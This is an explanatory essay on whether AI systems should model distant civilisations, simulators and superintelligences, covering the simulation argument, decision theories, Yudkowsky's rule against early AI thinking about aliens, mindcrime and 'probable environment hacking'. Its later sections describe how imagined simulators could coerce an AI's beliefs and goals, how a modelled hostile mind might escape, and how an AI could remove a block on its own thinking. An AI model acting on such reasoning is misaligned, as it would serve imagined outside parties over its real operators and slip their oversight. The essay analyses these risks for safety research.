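# Whether an AI should model distant civilisations and superintelligences

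## Why an AI might think about minds it can never meet

A distant superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human and out of our causal reach. It might be beyond the observable universe, in another universe, or outside a computer simulation that contains us. Nobody has observed one, but several writers on AI safety expect that an advanced AI would reason about such minds, and that its conclusions could change what it does on Earth. Some want to keep early AI systems from thinking about them at all. Others think a ban would fail, or that an AI that reasons well about distant minds would be safer and do more good.

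An AI might start thinking about distant minds while answering an ordinary scientific question. Suppose an astronomer asks a very capable AI to explain the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between a universe rich in habitable planets and the absence of any sign of aliens. (This example is from *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment.) The AI considers possible explanations. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) lists four: no old civilisation arose close enough to reach us, such civilisations spread very thinly, they are here but too faint to detect, or social or ethical constraints stop every one of them from sending probes. To judge the last explanation, the AI has to work out what very old and powerful civilisations want. It does this by modelling them, which means representing their minds in enough detail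 to predict what they would choose. It could then easily go on to ask what they would want from an AI on Earth.

*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) estimates the probability that humanity would have received an alien signal during the Space Age. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median was below 0.42. It fell below 0.06 if life elsewhere needs about 4.5 billion years to reach our stage, as it did on Earth. On these estimates, the silence needs no special explanation and provides very little evidence about who exists further away.

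### Grounds for believing in distant minds

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) collects the reasons for thinking that such minds exist. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale. He thinks there probably is one, partly because many kinds of beings would qualify, including galactic civilisations, simulators or a god. The evidence for these possibilities varies greatly.

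The best-supported reason is the size of the universe. If space is flat or open (it does not curve back on itself like the surface of a sphere), is much the same everywhere, and has no loops that would bring someone travelling in a straight line back to where they started, then it is infinite. Bostrom argues that such a universe contains infinitely many civilisations, some of them extremely advanced.

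Measurements are consistent with this picture but don't settle it. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) reports that data from a microwave telescope in Chile are fully consistent with flat space. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which uses a survey of galaxies and quasars, reports a preference of about two standard deviations for an open universe, though its results are also consistent with flatness. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) notes that older data from the Planck satellite, taken alone, had favoured a closed and finite universe. Even a closed universe would have to be huge. The Chilean team put its radius of curvature above 343 billion light-years, which implies a volume well over a thousand times what we can observe. Nobody knows how rarely civilisations arise, so nobody knows whether a thousand such volumes would contain another one. Bostrom himself calls it arguably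 unlikely that the observable part does. Concluding that the universe is infinite also requires assuming that space stays the same beyond the horizon, which no telescope can check.

A multiverse would contain many more places for minds to arise, though the evidence for one is weaker. Some theories of cosmic inflation, the rapid early expansion of space, predict a vast or infinite number of other universes, and string theory seems to permit a vast number of kinds of universe. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics implies branches of reality in which advanced civilisations exist. Bostrom cautions that those branches may carry so little weight that they should count for little in a decision, in which case many-worlds would not change the expected amount of cosmic host. He also mentions the self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses that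 imply more observers, and so for a crowded cosmos. This assumption conflicts with rival theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world.

That leaves the simulation argument, the most disputed of the main grounds. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, starts from computing power. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating the mental life of all humans in history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations in total. One such machine could do it in a second with about a millionth of its capacity. Let p be the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive long enough to build such machines, q the fraction of those that care to simulate their ancestors, and N the average number of simulations that an interested civilisation runs. The share of people with experiences like ours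 who live in simulations is then

pqN ÷ (pqN + 1)

With N at a million and p and q each at one in a hundred, pqN is 100 and the share is 100/101, or about 99%. Because N could be far larger, the share is close to 1 unless p or q is close to zero. So either almost no civilisation gets that far, or almost none of the ones that get that far run such simulations, or almost everyone like us lives in one. Under the "bland indifference principle", if a fraction x of people like you live in simulations and you have no evidence about which group you are in, you should believe with probability x that you live in one. Bostrom did not conclude that we live in a simulation, but suggested dividing belief roughly evenly among the three possibilities.

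In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), David Kipping objected that nobody has shown such simulations to be possible. He found that when he included that doubt in the calculation, the chance that we live in one stayed below 50%, however many simulations there would be if they were possible. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, thinks the chance is much lower. He argues that the simulation argument relies on what we know about brains and computers, but if we live in a simulation, our ways of finding out about the world are unreliable, and the argument loses its support. He therefore rejects the indifference principle.

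David Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers a similar worry by arguing that people in a good simulation have mostly true beliefs, so their science would survive the discovery that they are simulated. Schwarz replies that they would still be wrong whenever they concluded that no further layer of reality exists. Chalmers puts the probability that we live in a simulation at "at least 25 percent or so". Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, reports this figure but does not accept it. To persuade Godfrey-Smith, Chalmers uses much lower numbers. If there is a 10% chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible, and an independent 10% chance that somebody creates them in bulk, there is already a 1% chance that most humanlike beings live in simulations.

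Objections from physics are weaker. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated in 2025 that a universe like ours could not simulate another like it. According to a reply, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, this misses Bostrom's premise, and Bostrom's 2003 paper supports the reply. He required only enough detail that the inhabitants notice nothing odd, and he left open what physical laws apply where the computer is. Another objection is that undecidable problems in mathematics rule out a simulated universe. As *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) points out, this fails unless some natural process computes what no ordinary computer could, and nobody has found such a process.

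Competent people put the chance anywhere from negligible to a quarter or more. That disagreement matters more than who is right when deciding what an AI should think about, because designers cannot count on their AI to agree with Schwarz.

### Contact, simulation and prediction

A distant mind could exist without making any difference here. The familiar way for it to matter is through physical contact, such as the arrival of a probe or a radio message. Bostrom notes that a civilisation no one can reach today may come within reach later. An AI could plan for contact much as a government plans for a pandemic, and doing so raises no philosophical puzzle. But minds beyond the observable universe will never make contact.

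A simulator's influence is causal too, but it extends to everything the simulated inhabitants see. Whoever runs the program can edit the sky, reward one inhabitant or switch the simulation off. The simulator may have reasons not to interfere, for instance if interfering would defeat the simulation's purpose. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation has to guess what the simulator wants.

Two agents can predict each other without any contact. For example, a civilisation in another universe might have a great deal of matter and care about what happens on Earth, while an AI on Earth might want some of that matter used to support happy lives. The civilisation could model how the AI would act, and support the happy lives only if it predicts that the AI will do something for it in return. If the AI can work this out, the civilisation's wishes may give it a reason to act, even though no signal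 passes between them. Influence that works through agents predicting or resembling one another is called "acausal". It is demanding, because each party must predict the other without ever observing it. The AI must also count the other side's prediction as a reason for acting, and whether it should is a question for decision theory.

### Boxes, copies and three theories of choice

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, first published in 1969. A very reliable predictor presents a player with two boxes. One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, or nothing if it expected the player to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left.

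Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best causal effects, treating everything that happened before the act as fixed. The opaque box is already full or already empty, and either way taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so a CDT player takes both.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act you would most like to learn you had chosen, given what that choice reveals about predictions and about similar agents. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, players who take one box average $900,000 and players who take both average $101,000, so EDT recommends taking one. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

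Updateless theories belong to a newer family called logical decision theories. They recommend the policy that does best given that every copy of the agent also follows it and every accurate prediction of the agent reflects it. On this view, the player's policy determines both the prediction and the choice, and the best policy is to take one box.

The predictor can seem like a conjuring trick, so Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, uses a copy instead, in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A deterministic AI wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy, move it far away, and give both systems exactly the same inputs. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. The original AI then receives:

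| | Copy sends | Copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| AI sends | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| AI takes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the copy does, the AI gets $1,000 more by taking, and its act cannot cause the copy to do anything, so CDT recommends taking. The copy reasons the same way, and both end up with $1,000. Under EDT or an updateless theory, both send and both end up with a million. The AI can never get $0 or $1,001,000, because those outcomes require the two to choose differently, and two runs of one program on the same inputs cannot do that. Carlsmith concludes that CDT is wrong, pointing out that whatever the AI writes on its whiteboard will also appear on the copy's whiteboard light-years away.

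One reader of the essay objected that if the program in fact takes the $1,000, then "if it had sent the money" describes a contradiction, from which anything follows. Defenders of the logical theories have no complete answer. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* concedes that nobody has an exact method for working out what would follow if a fixed algorithm had a different output.

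A distant alien would not be an exact copy of an AI on Earth, but EDT doesn't require it to be. With the sums above, EDT favours sending as long as the AI's sending raises the probability that the alien sends by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The threshold is that low only because the prize is a thousand times the temptation. If the two sums were closer, the alien would have to resemble the AI much more closely.

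EDT and the updateless theories also disagree in cases that affect how easily a clever stranger could exploit an AI. In an example from Arbital, an honest and skilled predictor writes to the owner of an apartment block that either the building has termites, which would cost about $1,000,000, or the predictor expected the owner to reply with $1,000, but not both. An EDT owner pays, because paying is evidence that the building has no termites. An updateless owner refuses, because a policy of paying has no effect on whether there are termites and makes such a letter more likely. In another case, Parfit's Hitchhiker, a selfish driver who reads faces well will rescue a traveller from the desert only if the traveller will pay $1,000 on reaching town. An EDT traveller would have no reason to pay once safe, so the driver leaves him there, whereas an updateless traveller would pay and is rescued.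 An AI never sees a mind beyond its causal reach deliver its side of a deal, so the termite letter is the more relevant warning.

Contact and simulation matter under all of these theories because both work through ordinary causation. Prediction without contact normally matters only under EDT and the updateless theories. A CDT agent ignores a forecast made in another universe because nothing it does can alter that forecast. It has a good causal reason to turn itself into a one-boxer before a predictor on Earth examines it, but rewriting itself would have no effect in the other universe.

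Even an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) might have a reason to think about some distant minds. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), Radford Neal defends CDT and would take both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem that present technology could stage. But he argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts, and that the simulated player, if conscious, could not tell that it was not the real one. A player who may be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box, because the simulation's choice determines what goes into the opaque box. If Neal is right, a distant mind could also matter to a CDT agent that cares what happens outside the simulation, but only if that mind predicted the agent in this much detail.

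Philosophers have not settled which theory is correct. In a 2009 survey that Carlsmith cites, 31% favoured two boxes and 21% one box, and about half of the rest did not know the problem well enough to answer. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Arvid Sjölander (2026) asks which theory a policy-maker should instil in a whole population. The answer depends on a detail that the usual story leaves vague, which is how much a switch from EDT to CDT would raise the chance of a two-box forecast. EDT earns more if the increase exceeds the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here one in a thousand, and CDT earns more if the increase is smaller.

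### Task AIs and Sovereigns

How much of this an AI needs to consider depends on its job. A task AI, or "genie", carries out jobs its operators set, each of which takes limited effort and then ends. A Sovereign pursues long-term goals across the whole world, acting on its own judgement. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives reasons why a task AI may be easier to make safe. Such an AI can check with its operators before and during a job, and they can limit its powers to what the job requires. Explaining to it how to cure cancer without killing patients is difficult, but may also be simpler than explaining everything that people value. The drawback is that its operators would always be tempted to misuse it. One commenter on the page doubts that the arrangement can last, because needing a human for every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical.

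A Sovereign deciding what happens to the galaxy might well need a theory of alien motives, while an AI that designs drugs has no obvious use for one. But some limited tasks also involve thinking about aliens, such as answering an astronomer's question about the Fermi paradox.

The strictest policy is to forbid an AI to model distant superintelligences, as in AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's rule that early AI should not think about aliens. A more permissive policy would let an AI take up the subject once it reasons soundly about decision theory and its own reliability, and its makers have good grounds to trust its values. Others would encourage such thinking from the start. Bostrom's proposal that AI should respect the norms of older civilisations lends some support to this view, since an AI can hardly respect norms it has never tried to work out.

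## Yudkowsky's rule that early AI should not think about aliens

In Arbital's entry on distant superintelligences, Yudkowsky writes that an AI's makers should not let it model alien civilisations that might contain superintelligences or simulators unless they are extremely confident that the AI is robust and shares human values. He lists four risks. The AI might simulate a hostile superintelligence, which then escapes from the simulation. It might conclude that it probably lives in a simulation itself, and that its real surroundings are therefore whatever the imagined simulator wants them to be. A mind that exists only in the AI's imagination might blackmail it. And a detailed model of an alien civilisation might contain sentient beings, whom the AI could delete or cause to suffer.

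He then adds that no known task requires a non-Sovereign AI to think about distant superintelligences. He concludes that designers should work out how to build the first AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period".

Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on the premise that thinking about aliens is worth nothing to a task AI. He doesn't estimate how likely any of the four disasters is, and if the premise holds he doesn't need to, because even a small risk is then too much. The argument weakens if some useful task does need such thoughts, or if banning them has drawbacks of its own. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an advanced AI would naturally come to the subject, so its designers would have to remove the incentive to think about aliens as well as the thoughts themselves. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) wrote that nobody had investigated how to build a block of this kind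 that the AI would want to keep. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a limited AI would notice the block and remove it.

### A hostile mind inside the AI

An AI's rough model of a civilisation might consist of a few facts, such as that it wants territory and avoids war. A very detailed model would have to go through the same reasoning as the civilisation's leaders, so the AI would be running a hostile planner on its own hardware. Yudkowsky holds that the rule against having a hostile superintelligence near us also applies to a simulated one. He writes that it could break out "in any number of possible ways" but does not describe any. Perhaps the simulated mind would work out where it was and choose its answers for their effect on the AI reading them.

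The AI's own good behaviour would offer little protection. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2022 in an online novel he co-wrote, and *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces part of it. The passage sets out design principles for a limited AI that its operators can correct and switch off. Yudkowsky points out that an accurate model of a mind that breaks these principles has to break them too. The novel's remedy is that the AI should not model any other mind in enough detail to predict it accurately, which is broader than a ban on modelling aliens. Yudkowsky says in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* that he wrote the list of principles in an afternoon, though he had already written up some of them more seriously.

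In a comment on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the danger of a simulated enemy "really unconcerning". He argued that it arises only if AI development on Earth is going so slowly that having an AI speculate about aliens is a far better way to get a powerful AI than the developers' existing approach. His reasoning seems to be that an imagined alien runs on part of its host's computing power, so it could overpower the host only by using that computing power much better. Christiano considered such slow development a dead end for other reasons, so he saw no need to discuss this danger.

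Yudkowsky replied that he had a different kind of AI in mind. A task AI might have enough computing power and intelligence to be extremely dangerous, and be safe only because it prefers to use a fraction of them. While working on a limited job, such an AI might simulate an alien conqueror that is smaller than the AI but wants everything it can get. On this account, the conqueror is dangerous because it is less restrained than the AI, so the danger does not depend on slow progress or on the simulated mind being cleverer than its host.

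That answers Christiano's point for AIs of this kind, though Yudkowsky doesn't explain how the smaller mind would take control of the larger one. It also matters whether anyone will build powerful AIs that limit themselves in this way. In another Arbital discussion, Christiano doubted that they could compete.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a milder version of the hazard, which can arise in language models that only predict text, without a working copy of an enemy. Suppose someone asks such a model to continue a document that presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem, dated one year from now. To predict the text, the model has to estimate who wrote it. Suppose it assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to humans producing a solution that soon, and a 1 in 100 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists and would fake whatever document people were likely to ask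 for. The hostile author is then ten times as likely as the human one, so the model writes what it predicts the hostile author would write.

A model that imitates a malign superintelligence can be dangerous without being superintelligent itself. It would be unwise to trust advice even from a human safety researcher who was doing their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Developers could make a hostile author less likely by asking for documents from a world where powerful AI is less likely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But they cannot reduce the probability of a hostile author below the probability the model assigns to a hostile AI already existing and being able to fake the evidence. The AIs in this example are on Earth, but the same thing could happen with an alien author. Readers are in danger because they don't know the text is a guess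 at what an enemy would write, and so take it for an honest attempt at the task.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also argues, in a parallel to Christiano's objection, that predicting the future in this way is safe if misaligned AIs were unlikely to exist anyway and unsafe if they were likely. Christiano saw a similar pattern as a reason to set the problem aside. The paper concludes the opposite, that the method doesn't reduce the overall risk until somebody fixes the problem.

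Christiano's second objection was that an AI with so much computing power would surely be thinking about how to think. The main issue would then be whether it judges its own robustness correctly, a problem developers have to solve in any case. A commenter on Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry about AIs that avoid modelling minds, similarly argued that if an AI is under control until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble one way or another.

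Yudkowsky did not reply to this separately, but his novel suggests a reply. Several of its design principles should each stop an attack by imagined aliens from being fatal, and the ban on modelling minds is an additional safeguard. The ban could still protect an AI that has misjudged its own robustness, and its makers may not be able to tell whether it has. Much of Christiano's point still holds, because an AI that is wrong about which thoughts it can safely handle will get into trouble over subjects other than aliens. The ban therefore cannot replace making the AI's self-assessment reliable.

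### Mindcrime

A model of an alien civilisation could also do harm without anything escaping from it. Bostrom uses "mindcrime" for cases in which an AI's thinking is itself a moral wrong, for example because the AI contains trillions of suffering conscious beings. This could happen when an AI models humans, or possible future versions of itself. Arbital's *Mindcrime* also includes the case of an AI that considers the origins and futures of intelligent life on other worlds in great detail. In its thought experiment, readers learn that they are part of a superintelligence's thoughts about how life might evolve on a planet like Earth, and that the superintelligence is about to end this line of thought because it has produced too little useful information.

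The model only has to be a person. It need not be an exact copy of anyone, or the same person as the alien it represents. An efficient AI might reason about a range of possible individuals without ever simulating one, but some of its computations might still resemble a person closely enough to be conscious.

An AI might go into such detail because it suspects that undetected aliens are close to Earth, or that it is in a simulation and needs to know who is running it. If it follows a logical decision theory, it might also care about the effects its decisions have through copies of itself inside alien simulations. The models could outnumber real people, since an AI might consider many possibilities for each individual. The total harm could be orders of magnitude greater than all human tragedy to date, though still smaller than the loss of humanity's whole future.

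One remedy would be to test each model before the AI runs it. Yudkowsky calls such a test a nonperson predicate. It returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for many harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that contains a person. A test that always returns "don't know" meets this requirement but is useless, because the AI needs clearance for some programs complex enough to make good predictions. Clearing whole categories of program doesn't work either. Even a simulation of gravity could contain a person, because an enormous gravitational system could encode a computer that runs one. Bogdan Butnaru added in a comment on Arbital that the test might itself create people while analysing a complicated program.

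Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how hard this is. Christiano thought that a rough grasp of what people object to would prevent the worst cases. For example, an AI that wants to do what Yudkowsky would approve of after a thousand years of thought would soon realise that he would not want it to simulate him for that long. When in doubt, it could ask a human or avoid the computation, if doing so would not hinder it much.

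Yudkowsky worried that an imperfect definition of a person would miss some cases. If an AI trying to predict a real person may use only models that the definition doesn't count as people, the most accurate of those models is especially likely to be a person the definition missed. To get a better definition, the AI's makers might ask it what humans would conclude after long reflection, but working that out could involve simulating humans in detail, so the AI might have to commit mindcrime to learn how to avoid it.

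For aliens, Christiano's approach supports Yudkowsky's rule. Detailed models of alien societies are clearly a doubtful case, and if no task requires them, an AI loses almost nothing by avoiding them. The disagreement matters much more for models of humans, which an AI needs for much of its ordinary work.

Whether any of this could happen depends on what gives a being moral status. Phil Goetz complained on Arbital that Yudkowsky switches between "sapient" and "sentient", which mean different things. If moral status comes from intelligence, building any capable AI already traps a being with moral status, whether or not it imagines aliens. If moral status comes from sentience, all mammals have moral status too.

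Mindcrime remains speculative. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" and argues that current AI systems matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems satisfy them in some non-obvious way. Philosophers also disagree about which part of an AI system would have a mind. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), Keeling and Street defend the view that the characters a chatbot plays can have minds. Simon argues that if a language model were conscious, its experience would belong to the underlying computation and not automatically to the character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters can have minds that last through a conversation, but leaves open whether they are conscious.

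An alien that a language model imagines is much like one of these characters. If Simon is right, imagining it vividly doesn't automatically create another conscious being. But if characters can have minds of their own that can suffer, an AI could commit mindcrime by imagining an alien in much less detail than a full simulation would need.

### Which AIs are exposed

Yudkowsky qualifies the rule by saying that an AI is safe from these dangers to the extent that it lacks the capacity for "modeling a dangerous other mind or considering logical decision theories". This could mean that lacking either ability is enough, or that the AI must lack both.

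The second reading fits the hazards better. An AI that cannot model a dangerous mind cannot have one running inside it. An AI that never considers logical decision theories has much less reason to give in to blackmail from a mind beyond its causal reach. But this second AI could still build a detailed model of a hostile civilisation while answering a question about the Fermi paradox, and it could still worry about simulators, because their influence is causal. Lacking both abilities would not entirely rule out mindcrime, since beings in a model can suffer without being dangerous.

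The protection also weakens as AI improves. The milder hazard in *Conditioning Predictive Models* only requires a model to understand that malign superintelligences could exist and might try to do dangerous things. Today's language models can discuss this possibility at length.

### Whether the subject is a distraction

Christiano's last objection in the Arbital thread was that warnings AI researchers will dismiss as crazy need much better support than this one has. If several such warnings turn out to be as crazy as they sound, he argued, nobody will listen to a real one, and researchers will write off everyone who works on AI safety.

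Yudkowsky largely agreed about what to say in public. He would not prioritise this subject with people who already had trouble taking AI risk seriously. He compared it to nanotechnology, which he leaves out of his scenarios even though he finds the physics straightforward. But Christiano had asked for stronger evidence before anyone raises the concern, and Yudkowsky addressed only whom to raise it with. That part of the objection still stands, especially since nobody has shown in detail how a simulated mind would escape.

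Mindcrime is some evidence that a strange subject can stop being disreputable. According to its Arbital entry, "literally nobody" discussed it outside two small institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. By 2026 researchers were publishing papers on how many digital minds there might be and whether chatbot characters have minds. But most of that interest concerns AI systems that people use, and it does little to make the idea of hostile aliens inside an AI more believable.

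Christiano thought an AI was much more likely to kill its user directly than to spawn an alien superintelligence. If so, a safety team should spend most of its time on the first risk, though it could still take a simple precaution against the second. In the same Arbital discussion, Christiano considered AIs that act on predictions of what their users would want. The main new catastrophic risk he saw there was that such an AI might come to think it was in a simulation.

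## How distant simulators could change what an AI believes

A distant superintelligence can change what an AI believes about its surroundings by giving it reason to think that it is one of many simulated copies. Arbital calls this risk "probable environment hacking". Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* credits Christiano with spotting the security problem, and mentions a narrower suggestion by Rolf Nelson, who in 2007 proposed using simulations against a misaligned AI. Christiano replied that several people had probably seen the problem before he did. He had noted a related difficulty years earlier in *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano 2011). A mathematical description meant to pick out a particular person can go wrong if someone with far greater resources is simulating that person.

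### How the attack works

Distant simulators could target an AI whose goals refer to the causes of its inputs. For example, its makers might want it to do what they mean, not just what they type. The AI receives keystrokes, infers that people are typing them, models those people and tries to do what they want. This usually helps, because a typing error doesn't mislead the AI. But the AI's concept of "my programmers" then refers to whoever or whatever is causing the keystrokes.

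A superintelligence in another universe might want Earth's corner of space filled with giant crystals. It could not observe Earth or send anything here, but it could work out what kinds of AI young civilisations tend to build, then run a million copies of an AI like ours. Each copy would receive inputs that the AI on Earth could not tell from its own. In every copy, the keystrokes would come from a program written by the superintelligence, whose real goal is the crystals.

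The AI on Earth considers where the keystrokes it receives come from. It realises that such a superintelligence would have a reason to run the copies, and that it can't tell from the inside whether it is one of them. The copies would greatly outnumber the original, so it concludes that it is probably a copy. It still tries to do what its programmers want, but its best guess about who they are has changed. It therefore starts making crystals on Earth, even though its real programmers asked for something else. Arbital compares this to a "remote root attack", in which an intruder takes full control of a computer over a network. An AI that learns human values by watching people has the same weakness, because a copy would be watching people the simulator had invented.

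The harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence, because nothing travels from the other universe to Earth. Copies of the AI running elsewhere make no difference to what it does if it never thinks about distant minds, and believing in such copies has the same effect on Earth whether or not anyone is running them.

A superintelligence would do best if the AI believed in the copies without anyone having to run them, so it needs a reason to run them. If it follows a logical decision theory, it treats its own choice as tied to the AI's prediction of that choice. An AI that predicts well will expect copies only if the superintelligence really makes them, which gives the superintelligence a reason to make them. Running them also takes few resources compared with what the superintelligence could gain, which is everything the AI could ever reach and reshape. The AI can follow this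 reasoning too, so it expects the copies.

Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default under three conditions:

- The AI reasons about the causes of its inputs as something that is itself part of the physical world, an approach he calls naturalised induction.
- It thinks that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories, and that they care what happens in the part of the universe Earth can still affect.
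- Its goals are of a kind that somebody can redirect by changing its beliefs about its surroundings.

The AI can follow causal decision theory and still meet all three, because a simulator's influence is causal. Only the superintelligence needs a non-causal one. A purely causal reasoner in another universe might run copies, but only for some other purpose, such as studying history.

Several superintelligences with different aims might run copies of the AI. The AI would then be unsure which of them had simulated its programmers, but it would still doubt that its programmers were the people on Earth.

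### Counting the copies

How confident the AI should be that it is a copy depends on a disputed question about probability. Let q be the chance that a simulator runs N copies that the AI can't tell from itself; otherwise, nobody runs any. Either way, there is one unsimulated AI on Earth.

One method settles how likely each possible world is, and then divides that probability equally among the observers in it who could be you. In the world with copies, N of the N + 1 indistinguishable AIs are simulated. In the world without them, none are. The chance of being simulated is therefore

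qN ÷ (N + 1)

With q at 0.01 and N at a million, this comes to about 1%. It can never exceed q, however many copies the simulator runs. Kipping found a ceiling of 50% with the same formula because he gave even odds to the hypothesis that anybody runs such simulations, which sets q to one half.

The self-indication assumption instead makes a world count for more the more observers it holds in your position. The world with copies gets a weight of q(N + 1), and the world without them gets 1 − q. Together these add up to 1 + qN, and the copies account for qN of that. The chance of being simulated is now

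qN ÷ (1 + qN)

The same numbers give 10,000/10,001, or about 99.99%. With q fixed at 0.01, the two methods compare as follows:

| Number of copies (N) | Weighting observers within each world | Weighting worlds by their observers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 million | 1% | 99.99% |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 99.99999999% |

Under the self-indication assumption, a large enough number of simulated copies can outweigh the implausibility of the simulator. Even if the AI gives the simulator only a one-in-a-billion chance of existing, it will think itself more likely than not to be a copy if the imagined simulator runs more than a billion copies of it.

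The first method has trouble with simple cases. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, describes one in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people. On heads, one person gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones. On tails, all ten get red. You wake up in a red jacket. You were ten times as likely to get a red jacket on tails, so the chance of heads should fall to 1 in 11. The first method leaves it at one half, because both worlds contain somebody in your position and the method doesn't depend on how many. Some philosophers accept that answer, but Carlsmith thinks they are wrong and prefers the self-indication assumption.

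The self-indication assumption has an awkward consequence of its own, known as the Presumptuous Philosopher. Suppose two theories of physics fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells the physicists to cancel their experiment, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Carlsmith suggests that we should consider accepting this. Xu makes a similar point about simulations in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, which draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. Even someone who suspects that simulations are difficult, or that simulated people would not be conscious, has to allow for being wrong. If they are wrong, there could be trillions upon trillions of simulated observers, and the assumption gives that possibility overwhelming weight.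 Xu and Shulman do not endorse the assumption. They prefer a theory of which decisions to make over a theory of which observer you are, partly to avoid "self-destructive anthropic confusions".

The main rival is the self-sampling assumption, which favours worlds where a high fraction of some wider group, called a reference class, is in exactly your position. This gives the right answer about the jackets. For simulated AIs, though, the answer depends on whom you include in the reference class. Suppose it covers all humans and AIs, and Earth has ten billion people. The formula gives about 99.99% if the simulator runs its million copies without simulating any people around them, but 1% if it also simulates ten billion people for each copy. Carlsmith considers the lack of a principled way to choose the reference class a serious problem for this approach.

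The uncertainty about method matters much less if simulated and unsimulated copies both certainly exist. Setting q to 1 turns both original formulas into N/(N + 1), which is 99.9999% for a million copies. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) defends this kind of reasoning with a story. Dr. Evil is in a fortress on the moon when an organisation that never lies sends him a message saying it has made a duplicate of him, in a replica of the fortress, who is having the same experiences. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should give equal credence to being himself and being the duplicate, even though his fortress is safe from attack.

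In Elga's argument, researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and doesn't affect the duplication. Al wakes up and learns that either the coin landed heads and he is the original, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga says Al should still be 10% confident that it landed heads. He would know just as much about the coin if the researchers had used it to decide which of the two to wake, and then waking up would give him no evidence about how it landed. But his confidence stays at 10% only if he began equally confident of being either man. If he had been 90% sure he was the original, what he learned would have raised his confidence in heads to 50%. Elga acknowledges that this step is the controversial one.

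Elga's principle applies only to people in the same possible world. He calls it absurd to extend it across worlds, because you would then have to consider yourself as likely to be a brain in a vat as not. So the mere possibility of copies does not commit an AI to thinking that it is probably one. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects even the limited principle. He argues that such rules usually confuse risk (known odds) with uncertainty (unknown odds), and that they lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. If he is right, an AI could reasonably refuse to turn a count of copies into a probability.

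For an AI, the case in which copies certainly exist may not be far-fetched. Suppose a large universe contains 100 unsimulated AIs that can't tell themselves apart, and a simulator makes a million copies of one of them. The chance of being a copy is then 1,000,000/1,000,100, or 99.99%, under both of the original methods. The 1% is now the share of unsimulated AIs that somebody copies, rather than the doubt about whether copying ever happens. The first method keeps the answer low only when that doubt applies everywhere at once, for instance because such copies might be impossible to make. The doubt is reasonable for conscious humans, the case Kipping considered, but weaker for an AI, which is already a program and can run wherever somebody has the same code and suitable inputs. Kipping also found that if humanity began producing simulations of the kind he discusses, we would very probably be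 living in one. In an infinite universe the counts become infinite, and Carlsmith concedes that this causes trouble for both the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions.

### Few errors or many

The damage also depends on how often the AI acts on its belief. *We can imagine two regimes* (Christiano, 2015) separates a weak version of the problem from a strong one. In the weak regime, beliefs about simulations cause the AI to make a few errors, and its operators limit the total damage by correcting them. Christiano still considered this a very hard constraint, because the operators must make sure that a few errors can never add up to a disaster. The errors could appear in all of the AI's prediction systems at once, so a second system that reasons the same way would be no use as a backup. They could also last until a human stepped in. But Christiano thought engineers would face much the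 same requirement for less weird reasons.

In the strong regime, the AI is extremely confident that it is in a simulation, say 99.999%, and could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano agreed that this would be dire, but classed it as a failure of learning, because an AI that has acted on the simulation hypothesis a hundred times and been wrong every time should have learned the general principle that it is not in a simulation.

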